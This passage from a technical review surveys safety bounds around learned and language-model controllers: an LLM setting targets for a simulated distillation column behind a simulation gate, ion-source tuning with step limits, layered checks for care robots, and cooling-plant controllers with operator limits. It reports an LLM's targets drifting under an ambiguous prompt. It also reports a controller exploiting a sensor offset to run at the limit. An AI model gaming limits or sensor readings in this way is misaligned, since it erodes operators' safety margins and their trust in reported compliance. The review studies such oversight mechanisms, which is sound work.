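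The robot also has to measure h correctly. If its sensor overstates the distance to the wall by 20 centimeters, the robot can end up 80 centimeters from the wall instead of 1 meter, whatever the value of α. The corridor system has a smaller error because its map consists of 5-centimeter squares. Mohammad and Bezzo calculate that an obstacle can extend up to 2.5 centimeters into the corridor between two measurements. They argue that keeping the robot's center one robot radius away from the edge covers this, but the robot's body takes up that radius, so the robot seems to need another 2.5 centimeters of clearance.

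Obstacles that the robot can't see yet are harder to allow for. In one simulation, part of an obstacle hid the rest until the robot had rounded the corner, and the corridor changed shape only then. The controller's bound jumps when this happens, and no planner can make that change gradual. The robot can prepare by treating the edge of what it can see as a wall, but it then has to slow down at every blind corner.

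Finally, the robot must have a permitted action at every step. Mohammad and Bezzo note that their method does not guarantee this, and their 25 collisions show what can happen without that guarantee. Designers can add a fallback, such as braking to a halt, for when the rules permit no action. The fallback also needs checking, because stopping in front of a moving forklift is unsafe.

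## A distillation column supervised by a language model

In the designs described so far, the lower level usually learned, while people or search algorithms did much of the planning. Designers can also put a learned planner above a conventional controller. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, tested this on a simulated distillation column, using a language model to choose the targets.

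A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. The component that boils more easily, called the light component, collects at the top. The simulated column has 40 stages and normally receives equal parts of two components. The top product should be 99% light component and the bottom product only 1%. The controller can change the flow of liquid returning from the top and the flow of vapor rising from the bottom. Each flow affects both products, so correcting one product tends to upset the other.

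Every five minutes, the language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, receives the latest measurements and proposes a composition for each product, with a short reason. Fixed rules reject physically impossible proposals, and a conventional controller then sets the flows. The language model makes only 12 decisions an hour, so a person could read them all.

### Model predictive control

The conventional controller uses model predictive control, which carries out only the first step of each plan and then plans again. It uses a model of the column to predict the composition of the products over a short period, called the horizon, and looks for the changes in flow that

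minimize Σ [(predicted composition − target)² + λ × (change in flow)²]

while keeping the flows and the predicted states within their limits. A larger weight λ makes the controller more cautious. Rosenthal's baseline is a controller of this kind whose targets stay at 99% and 1%.

The model is linear, so doubling a change in flow doubles its predicted effect. The column behaves this way only near the operating point the model describes. Suppose the model predicts that one unit of flow removes one unit of error. For a single step and an error of 1, the best change is 1 / (1 + λ). With λ = 0, the controller removes the whole error at once if the model is right. If the column responds three times as strongly as predicted, the error goes from 1 to −2, then to 4, and keeps growing. With λ = 2, the controller removes the whole error in one step when the response is three times as strong, but only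 a third of it when the model is right.

Rosenthal found a similar conflict in the column. No single weight across a thousandfold range worked best both under normal conditions and far from them. A planner might help by setting temporary targets that lead the controller to the final ones in manageable steps.

### Better from a bad start, worse against disturbances

The study's main measure is the integrated absolute error, which adds up over time how far the products are from their targets of 99% and 1%. A product that is 2 percentage points off for ten minutes adds 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 to the total. Rosenthal compared the 95th percentile of this error, which only the worst 5% of runs exceed, across 16 combinations of feed flow and feed composition.

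When the column started away from its targets, the error with the language model was an estimated 0.351 times the baseline's (upper confidence limit 0.361). When the column started on target and the feed then changed, the error was an estimated 10.2 times the baseline's (upper confidence limit 16). In both tests, the language model's proposals went to the controller without a safety check.

The ratio makes the first result look better than it is. The errors were very large both with the language model (58.55) and without it (162.08). If the top product stayed 10 percentage points below its target for a full hour in all five test scenarios, the total error would be only 30. About 416 of the language model's 800 runs in this test failed. A failed run has no final error, so the comparison probably leaves out many of the hardest cases. Rosenthal raises this objection to the results of a second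 model, Nemotron-3-Super, which completed only 33 of its 800 runs, but it also applies to DeepSeek.

When the column is already on target, the language model usually has nothing useful to add, because the right proposal after a disturbance is nearly always the same target. At one operating point, however, a 20% rise in feed made the bottom product drift, and in six of ten runs the language model proposed the drifted composition as the next target. The controller moved the column there, the product drifted further, and the next proposal followed the drift. In one case, the light component in the bottom product was rising toward 69%.

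The drift was caused by an ambiguous prompt, which instructed the language model to minimize the error without defining the error as the distance from the operators' targets. Adding one instruction reduced the drifting runs from six in ten to none and the median error from 6.40 to 0.126. It also eliminated the drift at a second operating point, where five of ten runs had drifted.

Rosenthal concludes that language models do not belong in this kind of regulation. The prompt experiment weakens that conclusion, because a 95th percentile depends on the worst runs, and one sentence in the prompt prevented the worst failures. Rosenthal kept the original prompt for the main results, so the ratio with the better prompt is unknown. Other results support the conclusion, however. With Nemotron, the error was still 1.7 to 2 times the baseline's. Rosenthal also used the original prompt to test DeepSeek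 above simpler controllers under normal conditions, and the error after each disturbance was 1.8 to 8.2 times that of the same controllers with fixed targets.

### What the gate changed

Rosenthal also tested a safety filter for targets, called the gate. It copies the current state of the simulated column, runs the copy 30 minutes forward with the proposed targets, and checks nine limits on purity, liquid levels and flows. If the copy breaks a limit, the gate blocks the proposal, keeps the last targets it accepted, and records which limit was broken. Engineers can edit the limits without retraining anything.

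At the operating point where six of ten runs had drifted, the gate cut the median error from 6.40 to 0.49 and the 95th percentile from 11.46 to 0.77. The gate limited the drift but did not reverse it. It accepted the early proposals because each moved the target only a little and the simulated half hour stayed within the limits. By the time it blocked a proposal, the last accepted target had already drifted.

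The gate blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals, most of them for a reason unrelated to drift. In 534 cases, it blocked the proposal because the target of 99% purity was also the upper limit. After a disturbance, the controller tended to settle between 0.004 and 0.06 percentage points above 99%, which counted as a violation. In 221 of the 590 cases, the gate blocked the operators' targets and replaced them with the same targets. In another 318, it replaced a different proposal with the operators' targets. In the remaining 51, the run ended because the gate had not yet accepted any target to fall back on.

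Fifty of those 51 were at a single operating point, where the language model had performed well without the gate. Every run there ended at the first proposal, so the set of bounds was not feasible. Rosenthal suggests aiming slightly below the purity limit but did not test this.

Under normal conditions, the gate blocked 11 of 12 proposals in every run of three of the five scenarios and held the operators' targets throughout, which effectively removed the language model. After a 20% drop in feed, the gate reduced the median error from 0.198 to 0.061, because the language model's proposals had been increasing it. But a system that always holds the operators' targets should match the baseline, whose error was 0.021, so the two systems must differ in something besides the language model, perhaps the controller's weights.

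These results may not carry over to a real plant, because the gate predicted the future with an exact copy of the column, which a real plant doesn't have. The tests also covered only disturbances, so nobody knows whether a gated language model would keep its advantage if the column started outside its purity limits. From such a start, every proposal fails the gate's check immediately.

### An ion source with fixed ranges and step limits

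Some machines have no usable simulator. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Control of Scientific Instruments with Nonstationary Responses through Multimodal Agents*, used a language model to tune ion sources, which produce the beams that heat the plasma in a fusion experiment. Operators fire a source in short shots and adjust five settings between shots. The condition of the electrodes and the vacuum changes from shot to shot, so the same settings can give very different results. Three consecutive shots with identical settings produced currents of 41.54, 0 and 33.65 amperes.

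A check that simulates the outcome is therefore impractical, and the researchers check only the settings themselves.

| Setting | Permitted range | Largest change per shot |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration voltage | 5–45 kV | 5 kV |
| Filament voltage | 5–12 V | 0.5 V |
| Arc voltage | 70–130 V | 5 V |
| Gas flow | 100–700 cm³ per minute | 50 cm³ per minute |
| Suppression voltage | 0–3,200 V | No step limit, but 4–10% of the acceleration voltage |

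The step limits give the operator time to react. Raising the acceleration voltage from 5 to 45 kilovolts takes at least eight changes, or 24 to 40 minutes at the usual pace of three to five minutes per shot. The suppression voltage can change much faster, and may jump from 1,200 to 3,200 volts in a single shot if the acceleration voltage goes from 30 to 35 kilovolts.

The check also rejects combinations of settings that have often led to electrical breakdowns. The agent compiles the list of these combinations from past records, and so helps set its own bounds. But the list can only remove options, so a mistake in it can't take the settings outside the fixed ranges.

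If the check rejects three proposals in a row, the operator has to step in. Otherwise, the operator watches and can take over at any time but does not approve each shot. The check puts a hard bound on the settings, however badly the language model reasons. Breakdowns can still happen at permitted settings, so separate hardware can shut the machine down.

Most of the language model's skill came from access to past shots. On historical records, the model later used on the machine chose the same direction of adjustment as the operators 52% of the time without past shots and 95% with them.

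On four ion sources, the agent extracted a beam in 310 of 360 shots (86.1%), compared with 1,421 of 1,695 (83.8%) under manual tuning. Chance could explain the gap of 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval about −1.7 to +6.3). The two sets of shots also come from different periods and had different objectives. If the operators were aiming for higher power, for example, their task was harder. The comparison does show that a supervised agent can run these machines without an obvious loss of reliability.

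It can't show how much the bounds or the operator contributed, and Shi and colleagues leave a unified log of rejected proposals and human interventions to future work. A beam also counts as a success even if it misses the target voltage or power. The agent raised the settings toward a goal in three series of shots. The last shot produced no beam in two of the series and an unusually short beam in the third. The researchers see these shots as a normal stage in conditioning a source for higher power.

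### Learned targets for cars and robots

The case for separating the levels is stronger in driving, because a language model is too slow to steer. In *Open-Ended Instruction Realization with LLM-Enabled Multi-Planner Scheduling in Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2026), passengers give a simulated car instructions in ordinary language. If a passenger says "I feel unsafe", the language model might choose a lane change to the left, then acceleration, then lane keeping. It writes a short script that starts each maneuver when a condition holds, such as a gap of more than 20 meters. Five predictive controllers, one for each type of maneuver, compute the path.

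The system calls the language model only once per instruction, and engineers can read the script. It completed 64% to 200% more instructions than other instruction-following systems and was about as safe as specialized driving systems. With only one call, the script may not cover what the traffic does next. The car can still drive safely then, but it may not do what the passenger asked.

Studt and Schildbach (2025) directly compared learned targets with learned actions in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Low-Level MPC for Multi-Agent Control*. In their simulation, two robots try to catch three faster ones among obstacles. In the hierarchical version, a learned policy picks a robot to chase and a point within 10 meters of it, and a predictive controller drives the pursuer to that point. In the second version, the policy chooses accelerations and a safety filter corrects them, while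 the third version omits the filter.

| | Learned targets | Learned actions with a filter | Learned actions alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which all three were caught | 99.4% | 96.6% | 0.8% |
| Mean time to catch them | 75 steps | 145 steps | – |
| Collisions per 1,000 runs | 6 | 6 | 986 |

The first two versions were equally safe, but learned targets halved the time. The filter corrects only dangerous actions, so the policy still has to learn both how to drive and whom to chase.

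The six collisions were possible because the minimum distances are soft bounds, which the controller can violate for a penalty that rises with the fourth power of the violation. If the distances were hard bounds, the controller might find no permitted action when another robot came too close. The limits on speed and acceleration are hard.

The 10-meter radius is an outer limit on the planner's targets, and people can change it without retraining. The policy outputs a fraction of the radius, so 0.5 means 5 meters at a radius of 10 meters and 7.5 meters at a radius of 15. When the radius was random between 5 and 15 meters, the robots still caught all three in 99.5% of runs and had five collisions per 1,000 runs.

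Wang, Jordana and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Performant Deployment of Autonomous Systems via Model Predictive Control*, argue that limits at the lower level hold even if a language model above it hallucinates or is attacked. This requires a controller that always has a permitted action, which is difficult to ensure with a short horizon. A car moving at 10 meters per second with a horizon of 0.2 seconds plans only 2 meters ahead, but it needs 10 meters to stop if it brakes at 5 meters per second squared. It can therefore satisfy every limit within its horizon until it is too late to avoid a wall.

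Their solution requires each plan to end in a state from which the robot can stay safe indefinitely. With a 0.2-second horizon, this raised the success rate of a simulated car from 90% to 100%. A simulated robot arm succeeded in 11 of 15 trials instead of 3. The arm used a learned estimate of which states are safe, so Wang and colleagues claim no formal guarantee for it. Neither test used a language model, but the argument doesn't depend on one, because if the lower-level limits hold for every possible target, they also hold for absurd ones.

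### Three layers of assumptions and guarantees

A robot can obey all its limits and still go to the wrong place. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that language-model agents need three separate checks. Each check is a layer with an assumption and a guarantee, and one layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. Their example is a care robot that must visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18, bring water if a resident needs it, and avoid disturbing anyone during rest periods.

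| Layer | Assumption | Guarantee | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | An authorized person made the request | The plan fits the request, the policies and the ethical rules | It rejects a visit during rest hours |
| Operational | The plan has passed the user layer | The robot acts only in conditions for which it is certified | It blocks Room 15 during a clinical procedure |
| Functional | Conditions and speed are within the certified limits | The robot avoids collisions and excessive force, and corrects itself or stops after a violation | It holds the robot when a resident enters the corridor |

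The functional layer can use barrier functions, as the mobile robots in the previous section do. When layers set different limits on the same quantity, the strictest limit applies. Layers pass problems upward, so if furniture blocks the way in Room 18, the user layer may have to produce a new plan.

The argument for exactly three layers is based on timing. The robot can check a plan against policy before it senses anything, but it can check the state of a room only after sensing it, and its own movements only while it moves. Bensalem and colleagues argue that a design with fewer layers must either skip one of these checks or include all three without explicitly separating them. The second option makes the claim hard to refute, because any two-layer system that works counts as a hidden three-layer system. The argument supports checking at three different times better than it supports building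 three separate components. The robot also can't always finish the policy check before sensing its surroundings, because whether a visit would disturb a resident can depend on whether that resident is asleep.

As with the rooms on a route, the chance that all the layers succeed is the product of their chances of success, provided that each is calculated for cases in which the earlier layers succeeded. With the paper's illustrative values, the chance that the robot stays safe is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 ≈ 0.86. If engineers know only how often each layer succeeds on its own, say 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, they can add the failure rates to show that the chance is at least 1 − (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.08) = 0.77.

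Bensalem and colleagues then add the probabilities that two layers fail together and present the result, 0.830, as a better minimum. It is a maximum, because the formula treats a failure of all three layers as safe. The exact value they calculate from the same inputs is 0.826.

All these numbers are illustrative, and nobody yet has a reliable way to estimate them for language-model agents. An agent's steps depend on one another, which violates the usual statistical assumptions. If several layers rely on the same language model, one misunderstanding can make them all fail.

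The distillation study supports the central point that limits lower in the hierarchy can't replace a check on the target. The gate allowed up to 3% of the light component in the bottom product, so it could not distinguish the operators' target of 1% from a drifted target of 2.5%. The missing check was simple, because a program could have compared each proposal with the operators' numbers. Such a check is harder for the care robot because nobody has expressed "check each resident's wellbeing" as a number. Bensalem and colleagues list translating such requests into rules that a program can check as an open problem. If a language model translates the request, it may misread it in the same way as the planner.

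A limit on a numerical target can be measured from the previous proposal or from the operators' own value. If each proposal may differ from the previous one by up to 0.2 percentage points, 12 proposals in an hour can move the target by 2.4 points. Measuring from the operators' value keeps the target within 0.2 points of it all day, but leaves the planner too little room to set temporary targets that might help it recover from a bad start.

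## Cooling plants run by a learned controller within operators' limits

In the distillation study, a language model proposed the targets and the researcher wrote the limits. When a learned controller runs a working plant, the people responsible for the plant have to write the limits, and many have never had to before. DeepMind, Google and the building management system supplier Trane developed BCOOLER, a learned controller for the cooling systems of large buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes three-month tests at two sites, a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

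Each site has a chiller plant, which cools water and pumps it around the buildings to cool the air. Chillers take the heat out of the water, and cooling towers release it outdoors. The facility managers set the bounds, such as a maximum temperature for the chilled water. Every five minutes, BCOOLER reads 50 measurements and tries to minimize energy use by choosing settings such as each chiller's water temperature and the number of pumps. When BCOOLER is off, the plant follows fixed rules that engineers wrote from experience.

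BCOOLER also has a small hierarchy of its own, in which rules written by the developers decide how many chillers run and the learned controller chooses the other settings. A chiller may not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so a decision to stop one depends on how much cooling the building will need two hours later. The developers wrote rules for this decision because the learned controller predicts only 15 minutes ahead.

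### Filtering 100,000 combinations

The managers and developers agreed on 59 limits on settings and 24 limits on sensor readings, such as temperatures and flows. At each decision, BCOOLER:

- generates about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy all the limits on settings;
- uses ten neural networks to predict the energy use of each combination, and the highest or lowest value that each limited reading will reach in the next 15 minutes;
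- drops every combination that it predicts will break a limit on a reading;
- picks one of the rest by predicted energy use.

The building's own management system then runs its safety checks and can change the settings before they reach the equipment.

The 59 limits on settings are hard bounds, because a program can check a setting before sending it. The 24 limits on readings hold only if the predictions are right, because water temperature also depends on the weather and how many people are in the building.

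To allow for errors, the filter uses the disagreement among the ten networks, which start from different random weights and see the data in different orders. For an upper limit, it keeps a combination only if

average prediction + α × spread ≤ limit,

where the spread is the standard deviation of the ten predictions. Suppose the limit is 25 degrees, the spread is 0.4 and α is 2. A combination with an average prediction of 24.0 counts as 24.8 and passes. One with an average of 24.3 counts as 25.1 and fails. If the manager lowers the limit to 24.5, neither passes.

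The new limit applies from the next decision, without retraining, because the networks predict the temperature and the filter compares the prediction with the current limit. A limit on a reading that the networks don't yet predict would require more training.

BCOOLER used α = 1. In the example, the two combinations would then count as 24.4 and 24.7, so both would pass a limit of 25 and the first would also pass 24.5. With a spread of 0.4, raising α from 1 to 2 has the same effect as lowering the limit by 0.4 degrees, but the developers choose α and the managers choose the limit. If prediction errors followed a bell curve with this spread, a combination that only just passed the filter would break the limit about 16% of the time with α = 1 and about 2% with α = 2. BCOOLER probably often chooses combinations close to the limit, because warmer water usually takes less energy to produce.

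The spread can't reveal a mistake that all ten networks share. Early versions often ignored the settings and predicted from the measurements alone. The ordinary rules had hardly varied some of the settings, so the plant's records contained little about their effects. Such a network predicts the same temperature for every combination of settings, so the filter passes all of them or none.

The developers found the problem by changing one setting at a time in the model, such as shifting a chiller's temperature by half a degree Fahrenheit, and comparing the predicted change with what engineers expected. Average prediction error had not revealed it. They then gave the networks fewer, more relevant inputs and trained them only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although they had about ten times as much data from operation under the ordinary rules.

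Collecting varied data requires some experiments on the real plant. In 95% of decisions, BCOOLER avoids uncertain options by adding the spread to the predicted energy use. If one combination is predicted to use 300 ± 5 kilowatts and another 295 ± 20, it compares 305 with 315 and picks the first. In the other 5%, it experiments by subtracting the spread and choosing at random, with a preference for low scores. The second combination, at 275, is then more likely to be chosen than the first, at 295. The filter is applied before both kinds of decision, so the experiments are also predicted to stay within the limits.

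### When no combination passes

BCOOLER hands control back to the ordinary rules if the filter leaves no combination or if BCOOLER breaks a limit by more than a tolerated amount. People can also switch it off at any time, and someone at Trane then has to turn it back on by hand.

This fallback keeps the building cool, but it doesn't enforce the limit that triggered it. The ordinary rules never had to satisfy the managers' new list, and they sometimes broke it. In the example, a manager might lower the limit to 24.5 degrees expecting cooler water, but if no combination passes, the ordinary rules take over and may run the water at 25. Only the management system's own safety checks still apply. Operators therefore need to know when and why a fallback has happened, or a stricter limit could lead to warmer water without anyone noticing.

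### What people found hard to write down

Luo and colleagues say that a facility manager can easily judge whether a situation breaks a limit. Listing all the limits in advance, in a form a program can use, was much harder. The managers had never thought about limits in this way, and the list needed repeated correction after testing began.

Some limits depended on conditions. One upper limit on a temperature t had the form

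t ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁)(o₁ − l₂) / (h₂ − l₂)))),

where the symbols on the right are a mixture of measurements and values chosen by the manager. This is a sliding scale with a tolerance of 3 degrees and a cap of h₃. Suppose the scale allows water at 50 degrees Fahrenheit when it is 60 outside, and 44 when it is 80 outside. When it is 70 outside, the scale gives 47, so the limit is 50 unless the cap is lower. An experienced operator may follow such a rule without ever having written it as a formula.

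Limits that were reasonable separately could also conflict. Suppose one rule requires two pumps whenever two chillers run, another requires a flow of at least 800 gallons per minute through each pump, and a third caps the total flow at 1,500. Two chillers would then need a flow of at least 1,600, so no settings could satisfy all three rules. In the real tests, the developers discovered such conflicts when BCOOLER produced no settings. They traced the limits involved and worked with Trane to fix them.

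Limits that were merely too tight were harder to notice, because BCOOLER kept running but saved less energy. The developers found several by comparing its decisions with those of the ordinary rule-based controller, which had used settings that BCOOLER would have chosen if its limits had allowed them. Some limits on readings were so tight that both controllers broke them, and the developers and Trane relaxed these too.

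Managers could run the same comparison before a learned controller starts, by checking each proposed limit against a year of plant records. A limit that the old controller often broke may still be right, since the old controller may have been running the plant badly. The engineers who ask for a looser limit may be the ones whose results depend on saving energy, so whoever is responsible for the building's comfort and safety should decide whether to loosen it.

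The developers considered replacing the limits with penalties but found it very hard to get specific values from people. A manager may know that the water shouldn't exceed 45 degrees Fahrenheit and that a brief excess is tolerable, but be unable to say how many kilowatt-hours one degree is worth.

Even a clearly written limit applies to a sensor reading, which can differ from the true temperature. At one point, the sensors inside the chillers read 2 degrees Fahrenheit higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45. BCOOLER learned to set the chillers to 47, which brought the main sensor to exactly 45. Luo and colleagues present this as a useful correction for a badly calibrated sensor. That is correct if the main sensor was right, but if the chillers' sensors were right, the water was 2 degrees over the limit. A controller that treated the chiller readings as correct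 would have set the chillers to 45, leaving an accidental margin of 2 degrees. A controller that saves energy by working at the limit uses up that margin.

### Savings and violations on alternate days

To measure the savings, Luo and colleagues alternated daily between BCOOLER and the ordinary rules, so that over two weeks each controller ran the plant once on every day of the week. They discarded data from the first two hours after every handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

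The ordinary rules were a fairly strong baseline because engineers had tuned them while preparing the sites. But the savings were larger in cool weather and at low demand. The controller has fewer choices when the equipment runs near capacity, so a test run only in the hottest weeks would probably have shown smaller savings. The developers also fixed software and relaxed limits during the tests, so the savings percentages weren't all measured under the same limits.

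According to the paper's introduction, BCOOLER saved energy while satisfying the constraints. In the detailed results, it satisfied the limits on readings most of the time, about as often as the ordinary rules did. This is good evidence that the savings did not come from breaking limits more often, but it doesn't show that the filter kept the plant within those limits.

Some of the savings came from a trade-off that the operators' limits left to BCOOLER. Running the cooling towers harder uses more power, but it gives the chillers cooler water to release heat into, so they use less. The ordinary rules kept the temperature of this water fixed, while BCOOLER adjusted it and set it lower on average.

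### A narrow range that operators widen

BCOOLER's algorithm came from Google's data centers. In 2016, Google had a system that recommended cooling settings for operators to carry out. The operators said that this took too much effort and supervision, so Google built a version that applies its own decisions. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes two checks on each decision, first in the cloud against limits that the operators wrote, and then in the data center against the local control system's limits. The operators can also return to the ordinary rules at any time.

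Two lists of limits protect against some failures that one list would not, such as a corrupted message between the cloud and the building. They don't help if both contain the same mistake about what the plant can tolerate.

Google restricted the system to a narrower range than the plant could use, accepting smaller savings for greater safety, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Gamble and Gao report average savings of about 30%, up from 12% at launch nine months earlier, but do not say how much more a wider range would have saved.

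In a later trial, the operator limited how many cooling units the controller could run. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested a controller in two server rooms of a commercial data center in China. Each room has 10 or 11 units that blow air over pipes of cold water and into the aisles between the servers. The operator first let the controller run four units per room, then six, and finally all of them, while conventional controllers ran any remaining units.

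The air units' energy use, relative to the servers', fell by 14% to 18% with four units under learned control, 16% with six, and 20% to 21% with all of them. The operator got most of the saving while conventional controllers still ran more than half of the units. Limiting the number of units under learned control is a useful bound because an operator can set it without knowing anything about the controller's predictions.

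The air in the cold aisles had to stay below 25 °C. The controller has no filter like BCOOLER's for this limit, which enters its training as a penalty for each sensor:

ln(1 + e^(T − 25)).

The penalty is 0.31 at 24 °C, 0.69 at 25 °C and 1.31 at 26 °C. It rises smoothly through the limit, with no jump when the air gets too warm, so the controller can still reduce the penalty by keeping the air cooler than necessary. Changing the limit requires retraining the controller.

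Zhan and colleagues report no violations in a total of more than 2,000 hours under the controller. If violations occurred at random at a steady rate, 2,000 hours without one would show with 95% confidence only that they happen less than about once every 28 days. The temperatures are more reassuring than the lack of violations, because the air stayed well below 25 °C.

This margin may also explain why the size of the penalty hardly mattered. On a small test system with 22 servers and a limit of 22 °C, making the penalty five or ten times larger changed energy use only slightly and caused no violations. By contrast, the results for the four-legged robot that ran in a circle depended heavily on the size of the penalty. Two other learned controllers on the same small test system saved more energy than this one under some conditions, but let the air get too warm.

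The controller learned entirely from 15 to 20 months of records, without experimenting on the plant. Those records came from conventional controllers that often held the fans at a constant speed, and BCOOLER's developers threw away data of this kind. Zhan and colleagues compensated by building physical knowledge into the model, including which sensors are near which cooling units, which made its predictions more accurate.

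They also smooth the controller's commands by averaging each with the previous four. If the controller raises a fan command from 50% to 100%, the fan goes to 60% at once and takes another 20 minutes to reach full speed. This protects the equipment from erratic commands but delays the response to a sudden rise in heat.

### Why the percentages are hard to compare

Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings from AI cooling are not always directly comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator would save. It notes that the industry still cites Google's 2016 figure of "up to 40%". The three field trials show why these comparisons are difficult.

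| Trial | Reported saving | What the researchers measured | What they compared it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centers, 2018 | About 30% | Energy per unit of cooling | Performance before AI control |
| BCOOLER, 2022 | 9% and 13% | Energy use of the chiller plant | Ordinary rules on alternate days |
| Chinese data center, 2025 | 14–21% | Energy use of the air units, relative to the servers | Conventional controllers on other days |

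BCOOLER reports the smallest percentage savings but has the strongest comparison. A comparison with past performance also attributes to the controller any savings from new equipment, better maintenance or milder weather. In the Chinese trial, the researchers selected periods with similar server loads but compared the controller's results from September to November with conventional control in May. A longer test ran the two methods for consecutive 14-day periods, and the learned controller again used less energy.

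The air units are also a small part of the cooling system. In the two rooms, they used about 4% and 6% as much energy as the servers. Zhan and colleagues say that cooling typically takes 30% to 40% of a data center's energy. If that was true here and the servers used the rest, saving 14% to 21% of the air units' energy would cut total cooling energy by about 1% to 3%.

Measuring one part of a system can also miss extra energy use in another. The Chinese controller slowed the fans and opened the cold-water valves slightly wider, which could have made the chillers and pumps work harder. Zhan and colleagues found no noticeable change in pump speed or incoming water temperature after their controller took over, but they did not report the chillers' energy use. BCOOLER's figure covers the plant that chills the water but not the fans in the buildings, which may have to move more air if the plant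 supplies warmer water.

The same problem arises between rooms. In *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, Khabbazi and Kircher (2026) simulate a building in a cold week, with an advanced controller in a quarter of the floor area. Letting that part get cooler appears to save $1.83, or 18% of its heating cost. But heat flows into it from the rest of the building, where heating costs rise by $1.21, so the real saving is $0.62, about a third of the apparent one. Under the model's assumptions, there would be no real saving if the controlled room had no outside walls.

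Khabbazi and Kircher found that 46 of 80 papers on field tests in commercial buildings described tests that controlled only part of the building, and none of the 46 explicitly accounted for this flow of heat. The Chinese trial largely avoided the problem within each server room, because its measurements seem to include the units that stayed under conventional control.

### A fallback that tolerates poor service

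Field results can also be worse than those of the ordinary rules. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on the heating system of a research factory in Germany. The controller had trained in a simulator calibrated with measurements from the real system. During production, the hot water was meant to be 70 °C, and the ordinary rules took over if the middle of the storage tank fell below 45 °C or rose above 85 °C. The learned controller resumed automatically once the temperature was back in range, unlike BCOOLER after a manual shutdown.

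| | Ordinary rules, simulated | Learned controller, simulated | Ordinary rules, real | Learned controller, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall from target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |

The simulation covered 90 days and the real test only three, from different starting temperatures, so the real comparison is much less certain. Still, the learned controller did worse on four of the five measures that Lademann and colleagues used.

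The limits were too wide to prevent this. A fallback that triggers only at 45 °C does not act when the water is a few degrees short of a 70 °C target. Operators could add a second trigger, such as a shortfall of more than 2 degrees for an hour, but the ordinary rules would take over more often, leaving the learned controller fewer chances to save money.

### The price of a tighter limit

None of these field trials varied a limit to see how much it hurt performance. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, did so in simulation, for a heat pump that keeps a house in Brussels within a comfortable temperature range. They compared a fixed penalty on violations with what they call a hard formulation, which requires zero violations. They measured violations in kelvin-hours (one kelvin-hour is one degree outside the range for one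 hour). The table gives average results for 14-day tests, with the fixed penalty set to the largest value in their main range. SAC and DDPG are two standard learning algorithms.

| Controller | Energy with penalty (kWh/m²) | Violation with penalty | Energy with zero demanded | Violation with zero demanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model predictive control | 2.16 | 6.5 | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC | 2.11 | 13.1 | 2.81 | 7.5 |
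| DDPG | 2.13 | 14.3 | 2.76 | 12.7 |

Requiring zero violations raised energy use by about 7% with model predictive control and by 30% to 33% with the learned controllers, but all of these controllers still broke the limits. A conventional controller used 2.50 kWh per square meter and had 59.1 kelvin-hours of violations, about half of them within two hours of a change in the permitted range. It had no forecast of these changes, so it started heating too late.

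The first improvements in comfort took little energy. With small penalties, avoiding one kelvin-hour used between 0.0004 and 0.003 kWh per square meter. Going from the largest penalty to a requirement of zero kelvin-hours used 0.07 with model predictive control, 0.13 with SAC and 0.39 with DDPG. A manager who tightens a loose limit may hardly notice the extra energy, but the same change to an already tight limit can require much more.

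Zero violations was impossible, because a test could start outside the range and the house had no cooling. The learning method raises the penalty for as long as it predicts any violation, so in every run the penalty rose to the researchers' maximum of 100. With a different maximum, the controllers would have used a different amount of energy under the same demand. They kept running and used more energy to reduce violations they could not eliminate, whereas BCOOLER produced no settings when people gave it impossible limits, and engineers then looked for the conflict.

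## A rule set that people can edit while the agent runs

When a facility manager changed a temperature limit, BCOOLER applied it at the next decision, because the limit was stored outside the learned model. The same separation can work for rules that aren't numbers, such as "this aisle is closed". *LiveSpec* (Khandelwal, Biswas and Sheth, ICAPS 2026) describes such a system. An operator adds, switches off or removes a rule in a web browser, and a simulated agent obeys the new rule set from its next step, without retraining. The operator sets the bounds directly, and a learned policy chooses the actions.

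The idea comes from a symposium paper by Khandelwal, Yip and Sheth, *Toward Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning via Editable Specifications*. They argue that when requirements change, people should edit a written rule set instead of retraining the agent, because retraining is expensive and can change behavior in ways nobody asked for. Their rule set has three kinds of entry:

- Hard constraints forbid an action in certain states, such as picking up a fragile item with too much force.
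- Preferences attach a cost to permitted actions, for example to favor saving energy when the deadline is more than five minutes away.
- Applicability rules describe when an action makes sense, such as putting only dishwasher-safe items in the dishwasher. They guide the policy, but nothing enforces them unless someone turns them into hard constraints.

### From a rule to a mask

A shield is a safety filter that works out which actions the rules allow. LiveSpec's shield checks each action against every active hard constraint and gives it a 1 if all of them allow it and a 0 otherwise. This list of ones and zeros is the action mask m. The policy then chooses with probabilities

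π′(a | s) = π(a | s) m(a) / Σ π(a′ | s) m(a′),

so forbidden actions have probability zero and the others keep their relative weights.

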